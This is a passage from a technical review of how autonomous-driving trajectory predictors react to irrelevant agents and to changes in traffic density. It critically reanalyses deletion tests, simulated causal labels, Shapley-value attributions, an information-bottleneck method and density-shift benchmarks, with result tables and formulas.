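| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 0.395 m | 43.0% |
| Some non-causal, as many as there are causal | 0.051 m | 0.378 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary | 0.089 m | 0.387 m | 51.0% |
| All causal | 0.145 m | 0.425 m | 42.7% |

When equal numbers of agents are deleted, deleting causal agents changes the error nearly three times as much as deleting non-causal ones. The networks therefore distinguish between the two groups, but imperfectly. Part of the change for causal agents is not a failure, because the driver might have taken a different path without them.

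Scenes contain on average nearly seven times as many non-causal agents as causal ones, yet deleting all the non-causal agents changed the error only 2.6 times as much as deleting just as many of them as there were causal agents. This is roughly what would happen if each agent moved the error up or down at random, since the combined effect of independent changes grows with the square root of their number. If the networks mainly used the total count as a cue, the error change should grow more steeply. The match is rough and may be a coincidence, but it suggests many small, unrelated reactions more than one large reaction to crowding.

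Deleting stationary agents lowered SceneTransformer's mean error in all three versions, by less than 1% in one and by 5% and 6% in the others. It raised the other networks' error by 2% to 3%. SceneTransformer's improvement is fairly good evidence that parked and waiting vehicles can make a forecast worse, because the rule for deleting them did not depend on their effect on the error.

### Four possible causes

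Roelofs and colleagues offer four explanations, with some evidence for each.

One possible explanation is overfitting. A network may have learned accidental details of the training scenes, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. MultiPath++ stopped improving on validation data after about 210,000 training steps, and after a million steps it reacted more strongly to the deletions. In one example, the overtrained network predicted that the car would slow down for no reason once the road around it was empty.

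Another possible explanation is distribution shift. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data, so deleting agents would itself make the input unfamiliar. This would explain why all the networks reacted more when a larger share of the agents was deleted.

The networks may also infer where the road is from the agents on it, although they receive a map. After agents were deleted from one scene, MultiPath++ predicted that the car would turn right in the middle of a straight road.

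The last explanation is that deleting agents may change which manoeuvres the six modes cover, and some of the largest errors arose this way. Because training rewards only the best mode, a network can use several modes for the same path at different speeds and leave out a manoeuvre. In one scene, SceneTransformer predicted the driver's right turn when all agents were present but not after the irrelevant ones were deleted.

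This list doesn't include the idea that attention is spread over too many agents, and the results give that idea only limited support. If irrelevant agents did harm mainly by taking attention weight from relevant ones, deleting them should have lowered the mean error, but the error rose for all six networks. SceneTransformer did improve without stationary agents, which fits the idea better, but Wayformer also uses attention and did not improve.

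### More data and random deletions

Training on more data made MultiPath++ less sensitive. The average absolute change fell from 0.448 metres (37% of the error) with 10% of the training set to 0.226 metres (25%) with the full set. Half of the data was enough for most of the relative improvement.

Roelofs and colleagues also tried deleting agents at random during training, each with a probability of 10%. When they deleted only stationary agents, the ordinary error of the MultiPath++ version that predicts all agents fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres, and its average absolute change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. When they deleted from all the agents that the benchmark doesn't require predictions for, including moving ones, the change fell to 0.209 metres but the ordinary error rose to 0.948 metres. Some of those agents matter, so deleting them makes the training data misleading.

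Using the human labels to choose which agents to delete helped less than one might expect. Roelofs and colleagues added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data and randomly deleted non-causal agents from them. For the version that predicts only the recording car, the ordinary error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 metres and the average absolute change from 0.150 to 0.138, or from 38% to 37% of the error. The two experiments used different versions of the network, so their results can't show which method is better, but the rule about stationary agents needs no labelling and can be applied to the whole training set.

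Overfitting and distribution shift explain equally well why more training data and random deletion of agents both help. Each remedy leaves a network fewer coincidental patterns to memorise and also trains it on more scenes with very few agents.

### Agents that inform without influencing

A predictor can reasonably react to an agent that has no influence on the driver. Suppose a lane is blocked a hundred metres ahead, out of view of the recording car's sensors, and cars ahead are already moving out of that lane. The driver has seen the obstruction and would change lanes whatever the other cars did, so those cars are non-causal. Their movements are still evidence that the lane is blocked, so the predictor should assign a lower probability to a lane change when they are removed from its input.

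The standard set by Roelofs and colleagues, that the forecast should not change at all, is therefore too strict for a predictor with incomplete information. It is unknown how much of the measured change comes from sound inference of this kind. The map and traffic-light data in the input should reduce the need for such inference, and it can't justify predicting a turn in the middle of a straight road.

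### Influence that the labels may miss

Rahimi and colleagues' first objection to the labels is that they leave out indirect influence. A cyclist may affect a bus, which then affects the car behind it, but a labeller looking for direct influence will mark only the bus. Roelofs and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. In a queue of five cars, they expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front, although braking by the first car could eventually slow everyone.

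The objection is valid, but how much it matters depends on when the first car in the queue braked. The test deletes agents only from the network's input, and the remaining agents keep their recorded motion. If the first car braked a while ago, the car directly in front is already slowing, and the input still shows this. If it braked at the last observed moment, only the deleted car's motion showed the braking. The predictor gets one second of input and must predict the next eight, so the braking has plenty of time to affect the cars behind. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the Waymo scenes.

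The other objection is that agents that don't matter individually may matter together. If two pedestrians block a road, the car still has to stop when one of them is removed, but it can drive on when both are. Rahimi and colleagues found in their own simulations that an agent often changed its path when two or more individually non-causal neighbours disappeared. The Waymo test deletes all non-causal agents at once, so they argue that it greatly exaggerates the problem.

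This objection probably applies less to the human labels than to the simulated ones. The simulation classifies each neighbour by removing it alone, so it would label both pedestrians non-causal. A person looking at the same scene would very likely mark both, especially if instructed to include doubtful cases. Roelofs and colleagues use the example of two pedestrians to explain why they preferred human judgement to removing agents one at a time.

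### A simulation with known influence

To get reliable labels, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians with ORCA, a program in which agents continually choose velocities that avoid collisions. The simulation has no randomness, so running a scene twice, with and without neighbour $i$, shows exactly what difference that neighbour makes. The true influence $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the average distance between the target's two paths. The network's estimate $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$ is the average distance between its two predictions, and its causal error over $K$ neighbours is

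$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i-\mathcal{E}_i\rvert$$

If removing a neighbour moves the target's real path by 60 centimetres and the predicted path by 10 centimetres, the error is 50 centimetres. The table gives the range of this error for six networks.

| Neighbour | True influence | Sees the neighbour? | Average number per scene | Causal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
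| Non-causal | Below 0.02 m | Either | 1.3 | 0.024–0.049 m |
| Directly causal | Above 0.1 m | Target does at some point | 8.4 | 0.330–0.723 m |
| Indirectly causal | Above 0.1 m | Target never does | 0.5 | 0.354–0.724 m |

Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent networks are already partly robust to the removal of non-causal agents and that the serious problem is underestimating the influence of causal ones. The second conclusion is well supported. In every network, errors are more than six times as large for causal neighbours as for non-causal ones, and most of AutoBot's estimates were too low.

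The first half is weaker, because the small errors largely follow from the definition. A non-causal neighbour moves the real path by less than 2 centimetres, so a network that ignored all neighbours would have an error below 2 centimetres for this group, lower than any of the six networks achieved. Their errors of 2.4 to 4.9 centimetres show a small overreaction and are not evidence that the networks can recognise which neighbours matter.

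The results also suggest a trade-off. The network with the smallest errors for causal neighbours had the largest error for non-causal ones, as would be expected if some networks respond more to all neighbours. The network with the lowest displacement error (0.237 metres) had the largest error for direct influence (0.723 metres), so accuracy on ordinary scenes is a poor guide to whether a network has learned how agents interact.

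The simulation and the Waymo test conflict less than the dispute implies. If twenty irrelevant agents each moved a forecast by 3 centimetres in unrelated directions, deleting them all would move it by about 13 centimetres, within the 7 to 23 centimetres that Roelofs and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose, since one study has simulated pedestrians without a map and the other has real cars. But the simulated scenes contain only about one non-causal neighbour each, so a problem that builds up over dozens of agents could hardly have shown up in them.

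### Training on who matters more

Rahimi and colleagues then used the known influences to train a network. Their method compares the network's internal summary of a scene with its summary of the same scene without neighbour $i$. The distance $d_i$ between the two is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For two neighbours with true influences $\mathcal{E}_i<\mathcal{E}_j$, the extra loss is

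$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max(0,\ d_i-d_j+m)$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.001. Take a neighbour A whose removal moves the target by 5 centimetres and a neighbour B whose removal moves it by 50. If the summary changes by 0.004 without A and by 0.002 without B, the order is wrong and the loss is 0.003. It falls to zero once removing B changes the summary by at least 0.001 more than removing A. A simpler contrastive version distinguishes only between causal and non-causal neighbours.

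The ranking loss reduced AutoBot's causal errors at every level of true influence, and by more than the contrastive loss did. Rahimi and colleagues also tested the network on two kinds of unfamiliar scene, one with more agents and one with people walking along a narrow street. On both, the network trained with the ranking loss generally had lower displacement errors than the ordinary network and one trained with random deletions of non-causal agents. These results are averages over five training runs.

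The crowded scenes average 30 agents, compared with 13 in training, so they test agent density more directly than the noise experiment by Liu and colleagues. They still don't isolate the effect of irrelevant agents, because directly causal neighbours increased from 8.4 to 12.3 per scene while non-causal ones increased from 1.3 to 9.5. Some of the added agents were also placed close to the target to make the interactions harder. The improvement could come from handling these interactions better, from ignoring the non-causal neighbours or from both.

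Real recordings do not label which neighbours influence a pedestrian, so Rahimi and colleagues trained AutoBot jointly to predict the paths of real pedestrians and to rank simulated neighbours by influence. The table gives the average error on ETH-UCY in metres, with one predicted path per person.

| Training | All sites, 25% of real data | All sites, all real data | University site, all real data |
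|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.550 |
| Plus prediction of simulated scenes | 0.542 | 0.507 | 0.527 |
| Same, with random deletions of non-causal agents | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.518 |
| Real data plus contrastive loss | 0.532 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| Real data plus ranking loss | 0.516 | 0.494 | 0.539 |

The ranking loss lowered the overall error by about 4%. With half of the real data, the network trained with this loss reached an error of 0.499 metres, lower than the ordinary network's error with all of the data. The loss also reduced the error on basketball recordings (from 0.562 to 0.544 metres) and, with a different network, on recordings made by a robot among pedestrians (from 0.379 to 0.342).

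The exception is University, the most crowded ETH-UCY site, where adding simulated scenes with random deletions gave a lower error than ranking (0.518 metres against 0.539). Rahimi and colleagues suspect that this site resembles the simulation, which would favour any method that trains on predicting simulated paths. None of these experiments includes vehicles on a road.

### Measuring each neighbour's contribution

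Removing one neighbour at a time misses those who provide the same information as someone else, and removing everybody at once doesn't show who was responsible. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, avoid both problems. They average a neighbour's effect over every possible group of the others:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

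Here $N$ is the set of all neighbours, $S$ is a group that doesn't include neighbour $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction error when the network receives only the neighbours in $S$. A negative $\phi_i$ means that neighbour $i$ improves the forecast.

Take an imaginary scene with a car ahead (A), a cyclist beside it who slows for the same reason (B), and a parked van (C) that misleads the network. The error is 2.0 metres without neighbours, 1.2 with A alone, 1.4 with B alone and 1.2 with both. Adding the van always raises it by 0.3. The formula is equivalent to adding the three in every possible order and averaging the changes:

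| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| A, C, B | −0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| B, A, C | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| B, C, A | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| C, A, B | −0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| C, B, A | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The averages add up to −0.5 metres, which is the error with all three agents (1.5 metres) minus the error with none (2.0 metres). Deleting only the cyclist from the full scene would change nothing, because the car ahead provides the same information, but the cyclist's Shapley value still credits it with some of the reduction in error. The error is lowest, at 1.2 metres, when the predictor is given the car and the cyclist but not the van.

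Makansi et al. introduced this analysis for trajectory predictors. They found that neighbours hardly matter on the standard datasets, even the most helpful neighbour in each scene. A simpler comparison of errors supports this. Without neighbours, the minADE of Trajectron++ stayed at 0.49 metres on nuScenes and rose from 0.30 to 0.31 on ETH-UCY. On recordings of professional basketball, it rose by 36%, and by 57% for a modified version with a separate connection to each player. The modified version used neighbours no more than the original did on nuScenes, so the predictor seems to have been limited there more by the lack of interaction in the data than by the network's design.

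A Shapley value describes how the network uses a neighbour, which may not reflect the neighbour's real influence on the road. Makansi et al. point out that a neighbour with real influence will have a value close to zero if the network never learned to use that influence.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each neighbour contributed to the negative log-likelihood of five newer vehicle predictors. This score is low when the network gave a high probability to what the driver did. They call neighbours that improve the score Super Agents and those that worsen it Confounding Agents. They then ran each trained network with no neighbours, with all of them, and with only the helpful ones. The table gives minADE in metres. Its last column shows the share of the helpful neighbours' improvement that disappears when the network also receives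 the others.

| Network | Data | No neighbours | All | Helpful only | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 | 46% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 3% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 | 3% |
| BeTop, joint prediction of two agents | Waymo | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 25% |

Jost and colleagues argue that the harmful neighbours nearly cancel out the helpful ones. This describes QEANet fairly well and BeTop less well, but it is wrong for the displacement errors of MTR and EDA. Leaving out the harmful neighbours reduces MTR's error by 5 millimetres, while that error varies by about 26 millimetres between training runs. MTR's probabilities might improve more than its best path does, since the selection is based on likelihood, but the paper's Waymo comparison does not include likelihood.

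Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of helpful neighbours also depends on the true future. Selecting them this way guarantees some improvement even if no neighbour does systematic harm. If ten irrelevant agents each raised or lowered the error by 3 centimetres at random, together they would make no difference on average. Keeping only the roughly five that happened to lower it would reduce the error by about 15 centimetres, more than the 9 centimetres that QEANet gains. A predictor on the road couldn't make this selection, so the column for helpful neighbours shows a limit that real systems are unlikely to reach.

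The column without neighbours also needs careful reading, because the networks were trained with neighbours present and an empty road is unusual input for them. MTR's error in this condition varied by 0.085 metres between training runs, three times as much as with all agents. A network trained without neighbours might have an error below 0.893 metres, which would make the apparent benefit of neighbours smaller.

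The Waymo comparison also leaves out the most crowded scenes. Exact Shapley values for 24 neighbours would take almost 17 million runs of the network per scene, so Jost and colleagues estimated them from random orderings of the agents and used only scenes with at most 24 agents. If irrelevant agents do more harm as their number grows, these figures would leave out much of that harm.

### Do separate training runs agree?

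Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting values, then checked whether the five networks found the same neighbours helpful. All five agreed on barely more than the one neighbour in sixteen expected from coin tosses. A single network run five times was consistent about most neighbours, so randomness in its output doesn't explain the disagreement. Jost and colleagues conclude that the networks don't learn stable relationships between agents.

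This is the most interesting result in the paper, but the measure may exaggerate how much the networks disagree. It counts only whether a neighbour helped or harmed the prediction, not by how much. Most agents in a typical scene have no real influence, and the sign of their contribution is an accident of training. Networks would therefore disagree about these agents at random even if they agreed perfectly about the few that matter. Weighting each neighbour by the size of its contribution would show whether the networks also disagree about the important ones.

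For MTR on Waymo, neighbours that human labellers had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast. Non-causal neighbours improved or worsened it about as often as chance would predict, but their effects were not always negligible. Those that worsened the forecast in all five training runs raised the negative log-likelihood by more than 4 on average.

These networks did better in a deletion test in the same paper. Deleting all causal agents changed MTR's error by an average of 61.7%, while deleting all non-causal ones changed it by 12.7%. For EDA the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%. In the 2022 test by Roelofs and colleagues, the two deletions had almost the same effect. MTR and EDA therefore seem to separate relevant from irrelevant agents much better than the older networks did, even if individual contributions remain erratic. Differences in set-up may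 explain part of the contrast, since MTR and EDA were trained on only a fifth of the Waymo data.

### Limiting what the network learns about neighbours

As a remedy, Jost and colleagues added an information bottleneck, a module that compresses what the network has encoded about the neighbours before it makes a prediction. Training minimises

$$L=-I(Y;T\mid X_2)+\beta\, I(X_1;T\mid X_2)$$

where $X_1$ is the information about the neighbours, $X_2$ the target's own motion, $T$ the compressed version of $X_1$, and $Y$ the target's future. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another when the target's motion is already known. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the future, and the second charges for everything kept, at a price set by $\beta$. An irrelevant parked car should then cost more than it brings. The method needs no labels.

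| Network | Error, original | Error, with bottleneck | Change when non-causal agents disappear | Change when causal agents disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 m | 1.042 m | – | – |
| LAformer | 0.948 m | 0.985 m | – | – |
| MTR | 0.673 m | 0.664 m | 12.7% → 11.6% | 61.7% → 58.1% |
| EDA | 0.654 m | 0.640 m | 17.0% → 14.8% | 72.7% → 65.6% |
| BeTop | 0.988 m | 1.018 m | – | – |

Accuracy improved by 1% to 2% for three networks and fell by 3% to 4% for the other two. QEANet improved by a similar amount when it received no neighbours, so its gain can't come from using neighbours better. The bottleneck also made the two nuScenes networks less sensitive to random noise in the observed paths. For LAformer, the change in error at the higher noise level fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

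With the bottleneck, MTR and EDA reacted less when irrelevant agents were removed, but their reaction to losing relevant agents fell by nearly as large a proportion. Most of the effect looks like a general reduction in the use of neighbours. If predictors already underestimate how much other people influence the target, as the pedestrian simulations suggest, weakening their response to all agents could make that worse. MTR did show one sign of better selection. The causal neighbours that helped in all five training runs improved the likelihood by about 3 on average with the bottleneck, compared with 0.5 without it. But the neighbours that helped still varied between training runs, and Jost and colleagues accept that the bottleneck doesn't teach a network to tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

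## How much accuracy is lost when agent density changes?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to about a fifth, and much of the larger figure may have causes other than density. In the most prominent vehicle test, by Navarro and colleagues, the final error was on average 21% higher in scenes with the most non-causal agents. But a network given no information about other agents also did 12% worse, so some of those scenes were harder for other reasons. An experiment at fixed intersections avoids this problem by comparing networks trained on different traffic densities on the same scenes. Training on a density that differed from the test scenes raised the final error for pairs of interacting vehicles by only 1% to 3%.

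Few studies directly test how a change in agent density affects accuracy. Three vehicle studies, one using synthetic traffic, train networks at one density and test them at another. A few others only sort a network's ordinary errors by the number of agents.

### Holding out the scenes with the most irrelevant agents

*ControlledShifts* splits about 45,000 existing Waymo scenes in several ways. Each split has 70% of the scenes for training, 15% that resemble the training scenes, and 15% that are unusual in some chosen respect. For the density split, BackgroundAgents, Navarro and colleagues counted the agents in each scene that human labelers for *CausalAgents* had marked as irrelevant to the recording car, and held out the scenes with the most such agents.

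The number of irrelevant agents ranges from 0 to about 500 per scene. The number of relevant agents is at most about 50 and has a similar distribution in all three parts of the split.

Navarro and colleagues trained four attention-based networks once per split, along with the naive network, which receives only the recording car's past motion. The table gives minFDE with six modes and the share of scenes with a predicted collision.

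| Network | Final error, familiar scenes | Final error, held-out scenes | Change | Collisions, familiar | Collisions, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 m | 12.76 m | +12% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.63 m | 3.34 m | +27% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 m | 5.45 m | +23% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Wayformer | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | +21% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.93 m | +21% | 5.7% | 3.5% |

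The reported averages, a 21% rise in final error and a 22% fall in collision rate, include the naive network. Without it they are 23% and 24%. When Navarro and colleagues split the scenes at random instead, the final error differed by at most 1.3% between the two groups, so sampling chance does not explain the rise. The collision figures are noisier. AutoBot's increase is about 20 of roughly 6,750 test scenes, and both it and the naive network's decrease could be chance. The other three networks' rates fell by a third or more, which is too much to be chance.

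### Did the networks see more agents or fewer?

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the test scenes. According to its method section, Navarro and colleagues masked the irrelevant agents in the held-out scenes, so the networks saw far fewer agents than in the original recordings, but according to the appendix, the scenes were "densely populated" with irrelevant agents. These are nearly opposite shifts, so the meaning of the 21% depends on which description is correct.

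Masking is the more likely reading. Navarro and colleagues describe it explicitly in the method section, and they explain the lower collision rates by saying that predictions rarely collide with non-background agents. If they also left the masked agents out of the collision count, some of the fall would be due to having fewer agents to hit.

On this reading, the experiment measures how a predictor performs in a crowded place with most of the agents removed, which a real car would experience only if its sensors missed them. It doesn't measure how a predictor trained in light traffic performs in a crowd.

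Masking alone probably doesn't explain the loss. Mean minADE rose by 23% to 35% for the four attention-based networks, compared with 2% to 8% in the deletion test by Roelofs and colleagues. Masking could plausibly have a larger effect here because the held-out scenes lose more agents than typical ones, but a good part of the difference must come from the scenes themselves or from the lack of similar scenes in training.

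### Density or difficulty?

The naive network helps to separate these causes because neither masking nor crowding can affect its input. Its final error still rose by 12%, about half of the 23% rise for the attention-based networks, which suggests that difficulty explains about half of their rise. Difficulty explains less of the rise in the other errors. minADE rose by 6% for the naive network and 28% for the attention-based networks, and the miss rate rose by 12% and 30%, respectively.

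If harder scenes raised every network's error by the same percentage, difficulty would therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the loss. That assumption is shaky because the naive network has no map, and much of its 11-metre error presumably comes from turns and stops it cannot predict. A scene with unusually many turns would greatly increase its error but have little effect on a network with a map.

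Navarro and colleagues don't report two tests that would settle most of this. Running the same trained networks on the held-out scenes with all agents present would isolate the effect of masking. Testing networks trained on a random sample of scenes would show how much the missing training data matters.

### What the robustness scores hide

The quality and stability scores that Navarro and colleagues compute for each network both have the form

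$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{m_{\text{familiar}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{held-out}}}{m_{\text{held-out}}}}$$

where $m$ runs over five error measures: minADE, minFDE, its Brier version, miss rate and collision rate. The reference is the naive network for quality and the network's own results on the random split for stability. A score above 1 means lower errors than the reference.

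MTR's stability on the density split is 0.991, the average of five values, one for each metric. With random splitting, its final errors on the two groups of scenes were 3.316 and 3.323 metres. On the density split they were 3.237 and 3.925 metres. Dividing the random-split errors by the density-split errors gives 1.024 and 0.847, and the square root of their product is 0.931. The same calculation gives 0.929 for the Brier version, 0.913 for minADE, 0.953 for the miss rate and 1.231 for the collision rate.

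| Network | Quality, density split | Stability, density split | Quality, all three shifts | Stability, all three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 2.46 | 0.82 | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.85 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Wayformer | 3.10 | 0.92 | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR | 2.51 | 0.99 | 2.24 | 0.99 |

By its stability score, MTR loses only 1%, although its final error rose by 21%. The score shows such a small loss because half of its weight goes to familiar scenes, where little should change, and because it counts the fall in collisions as an improvement, even though that fall may be a by-product of masking. Without the collision rate, MTR's stability score would be 0.93.

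Stability also compares separate training runs, with only one run per network and split, so random variation in training contributes to the differences, although Navarro and colleagues argue that the shift accounts for all of them. All the splits use the same pool of scenes, so a network's average error over the pool should not vary much. Wayformer's final error, weighted by the size of each group, is about 2.3 metres with random splitting, 2.5 on the density split, 2.7 on a split by road layout and 2.1 on a split by safety relevance. The safety split withholds the riskiest scenes from training, which is unlikely to make a network better overall, so differences of this size are probably partly due to chance. The 21% figure is less affected because it compares the same trained networks on two groups of scenes.

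With random splitting, AutoBot's average error (2.45 metres) is almost as large as its final error (2.50 metres), while every other network's average error is less than 40% of its final error. AutoBot's Brier penalty is also 0.69 on every split, which is the value produced by always giving all six modes the same probability. Something may have gone wrong in its training or output, so it is a doubtful exception to any pattern among the other three networks.

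### Risky scenes and unfamiliar roads

The safety split adapts a scoring method from *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023). The method is meant to find scenes that could have gone badly, including those where a driver avoided trouble by braking early. It first scores each agent on its recorded motion, using quantities such as acceleration, time to collision and how hard a following car would have to brake. It then replaces the agent's future with a path that continues along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, scores the agent again and keeps the higher score.

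Stoler and colleagues score a whole scene by adding up its agents' scores, giving more weight to agents near those the network has to predict. They adjust the total for the number of agents, so a scene doesn't count as risky merely because it is crowded. Navarro and colleagues adapted the scores to the recording car's point of view and held out the top 15%.

On these scenes, the average final error rose by 11% and the collision rate by 26%. Wayformer's collision rate, for example, rose from 5.2% to 6.6%. The miss rate rose by only 2%, so a benchmark that reported misses alone would have shown almost no problem. Part of the rise in collisions comes from the selection of scenes where agents come close to each other. A forecast that is off by a metre is more likely to collide with another agent there than on an empty road. But the naive network's collision rate rose by only 8%, which suggests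 that scene selection does not explain the whole rise.

Even on the random test split, MTR (5.6%), SceneTransformer (6.9%) and Wayformer had higher collision rates than the naive network. Only AutoBot's rate was lower, at 1.6%.

Crowded scenes and risky scenes overlap very little. The reported overlap implies that only about 2% of the crowded test scenes are also in the risky test set, compared with about 15% if the two selections were unrelated. This is probably due in part to dividing a scene's score by its number of agents, since hundreds of parked cars and distant pedestrians dilute the score. Still, the rise in collisions on the safety split can't be due to large numbers of irrelevant agents, because that test set contains hardly any crowded scenes.

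The road-layout split, called Environments, gives clearer evidence than the density split that unfamiliar scenes cause errors, although the average rise in error, 13%, is smaller. Navarro and colleagues turned each map into a network of connected points, grouped maps of similar shape and held out the most distinct groups, which are mostly long, straight roads with few crossings. The naive network's final error fell by 5% on these scenes, which suggests they are easier. The error still rose by 8% for Wayformer and MTR, 17% for SceneTransformer and 37% for AutoBot, and greater difficulty is unlikely to explain those rises.

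### The same intersections at busy and quiet times

In *INT2*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) come closest to separating the effect of density from the difficulty of the scenes. They recorded traffic with cameras and laser scanners on poles at 16 intersections in one large city. They labelled the 40% of recordings with the most interactions as rush hour, and most of these come from the morning and evening peaks. They trained one version of M2I, a predictor for pairs of interacting agents, on busy recordings and another on quiet ones, then tested each on both kinds. The maps stay the same, and comparing the two versions on the same test scenes controls for how hard those scenes are.

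The table gives the final error in metres for eight-second forecasts, using the part of M2I that predicts each agent separately.

| Predicted agent | Busy scenes, trained on busy | Busy scenes, trained on quiet | Quiet scenes, trained on quiet | Quiet scenes, trained on busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle meeting a vehicle | 4.70 | 4.84 | 5.38 | 5.44 |
| Vehicle meeting a cyclist | 6.22 | 6.19 | 6.65 | 6.94 |
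| Cyclist meeting a vehicle | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.47 | 8.01 |
| Vehicle meeting a pedestrian | 10.12 | 9.60 | 10.09 | 12.33 |
| Pedestrian meeting a vehicle | 2.05 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.56 |

Training on scenes with a different traffic density from the test scenes raised the final error by an average of 6% across the ten comparisons. For vehicles meeting vehicles, the rise was 3% in busy scenes and 1% in quiet ones. The largest rise was 22%, for vehicles meeting pedestrians in quiet scenes. In three comparisons, the network trained on the other density did slightly better, so mismatch doesn't always hurt or the measurements are imprecise. Yan and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

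Results were also mixed for the part of M2I that predicts how one agent reacts to another. For vehicles reacting to other vehicles, training and testing at different densities raised error by 5% in busy scenes and 2% in quiet ones. But for pedestrians in quiet scenes, the network trained on busy traffic had a 9% lower error than the one trained on quiet traffic.

Density also affects how people drive, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the number of agents. In the examples illustrated by Yan and colleagues, the network trained on quiet traffic predicted longer and more varied paths, while the one trained on rush hour made more cautious predictions. The networks seem to have learned how fast people drive in each kind of traffic, which is useful knowledge rather than a spurious cue, but it doesn't transfer. The difference in density may also be modest. Across the whole dataset, 78% of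 the one-minute recordings contain more than 100 agents, so many of the quiet ones are probably crowded by the standards of other datasets.

The table also shows that busier scenes can be easier to predict. When training and test scenes had the same density, the error for vehicles meeting other vehicles was 14% higher in quiet scenes than in busy ones, probably because cars move faster in quiet scenes. After eight seconds, a 10% error in speed puts the forecast off by 12 metres for a car travelling at 15 metres per second, but by 2.4 metres for one travelling at 3 metres per second.

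### Sorting errors by the number of agents

Traffic slows as it gets denser, so comparing errors in crowded and empty scenes can hide a weakness. In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted AgentFormer's errors on nuScenes by agent count. With a map, the final error fell from 4.67 metres in scenes with a single agent to 3.71 metres in those with nine or more. Without a map, it fell from 5.16 metres with a single agent to 4.15 with four to eight, then rose to 4.17 with nine or more. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra agents may mislead the network when it has no map, but a two-centimetre difference is weak evidence for this.

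Sorting by distance instead of number gives the opposite result. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compared agents whose nearest neighbour was less than 4 metres away with agents whose nearest neighbour was more than 10 metres away. All three predictors did worse on the agents with close neighbours. The comparison included only agents moving faster than 3 metres per second, which excludes parked and crawling cars but does not control for differences in speed among the rest. A close neighbour is much more likely to matter than a distant one, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of irrelevant agents.

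"Dense" has no common meaning across datasets either. The busiest nuScenes group above averages 11 agents. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 49 vehicles and 3 pedestrians in a typical Waymo scene. Argoverse 2 has about 38 vehicles and 3 pedestrians, and nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners, has about 33 and 21. Waymo and nuPlan therefore have similar total counts, but a predictor moved from Waymo to nuPlan would meet six times as many pedestrians.

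In *HiD2*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two vehicle predictors, QCNet and DeMo, on Argoverse 2 scenes with more than 50 agents and on those with more than 90. QCNet's final error was 1.24 metres in both groups, while DeMo's rose from 1.32 to 1.36 metres in the denser group. Miss rates rose by just under one percentage point. Yang and colleagues call this a clear degradation, but it is small. The effect of higher density is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because the first group includes every scene in the second.

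Yang and colleagues also created denser scenes by adding ten artificial vehicles to recordings that already had more than 40 agents. The added vehicles follow the lanes of the real map, change lanes or overtake by fixed rules, and give way to the recorded traffic. They trained each predictor once on 50,000 ordinary scenes and once on 50,000 synthetic ones, then tested both versions on both kinds of scene. The table gives final errors in metres.

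| Network | Ordinary scenes, trained on ordinary | Ordinary scenes, trained on synthetic | Synthetic scenes, trained on synthetic | Synthetic scenes, trained on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.573 | 1.584 | 1.537 | 1.701 |
| DeMo | 1.511 | 1.548 | 1.530 | 1.645 |

Training on ordinary traffic raised the error in the dense synthetic scenes by 11% for QCNet and 8% for DeMo, while training on dense synthetic traffic raised the error in ordinary scenes by only 1% and 2%, respectively. This suggests that predictors adapt to lighter traffic more easily than to heavier traffic, but the artificial vehicles complicate the comparison. A network trained on these vehicles also learns their driving rules, which helps if the test scores their paths. The recorded vehicles can't react to the added ones, which weren't there during recording, so the added vehicles are irrelevant to the recorded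 vehicles' paths. Reporting the errors for recorded and added vehicles separately would make this a much better test of how predictors handle irrelevant agents.

Adding the synthetic scenes to the ordinary training data reduced the final error by 2% for QCNet and 10% for DeMo in real scenes with more than 90 agents. Some of that improvement may come simply from having more training data.

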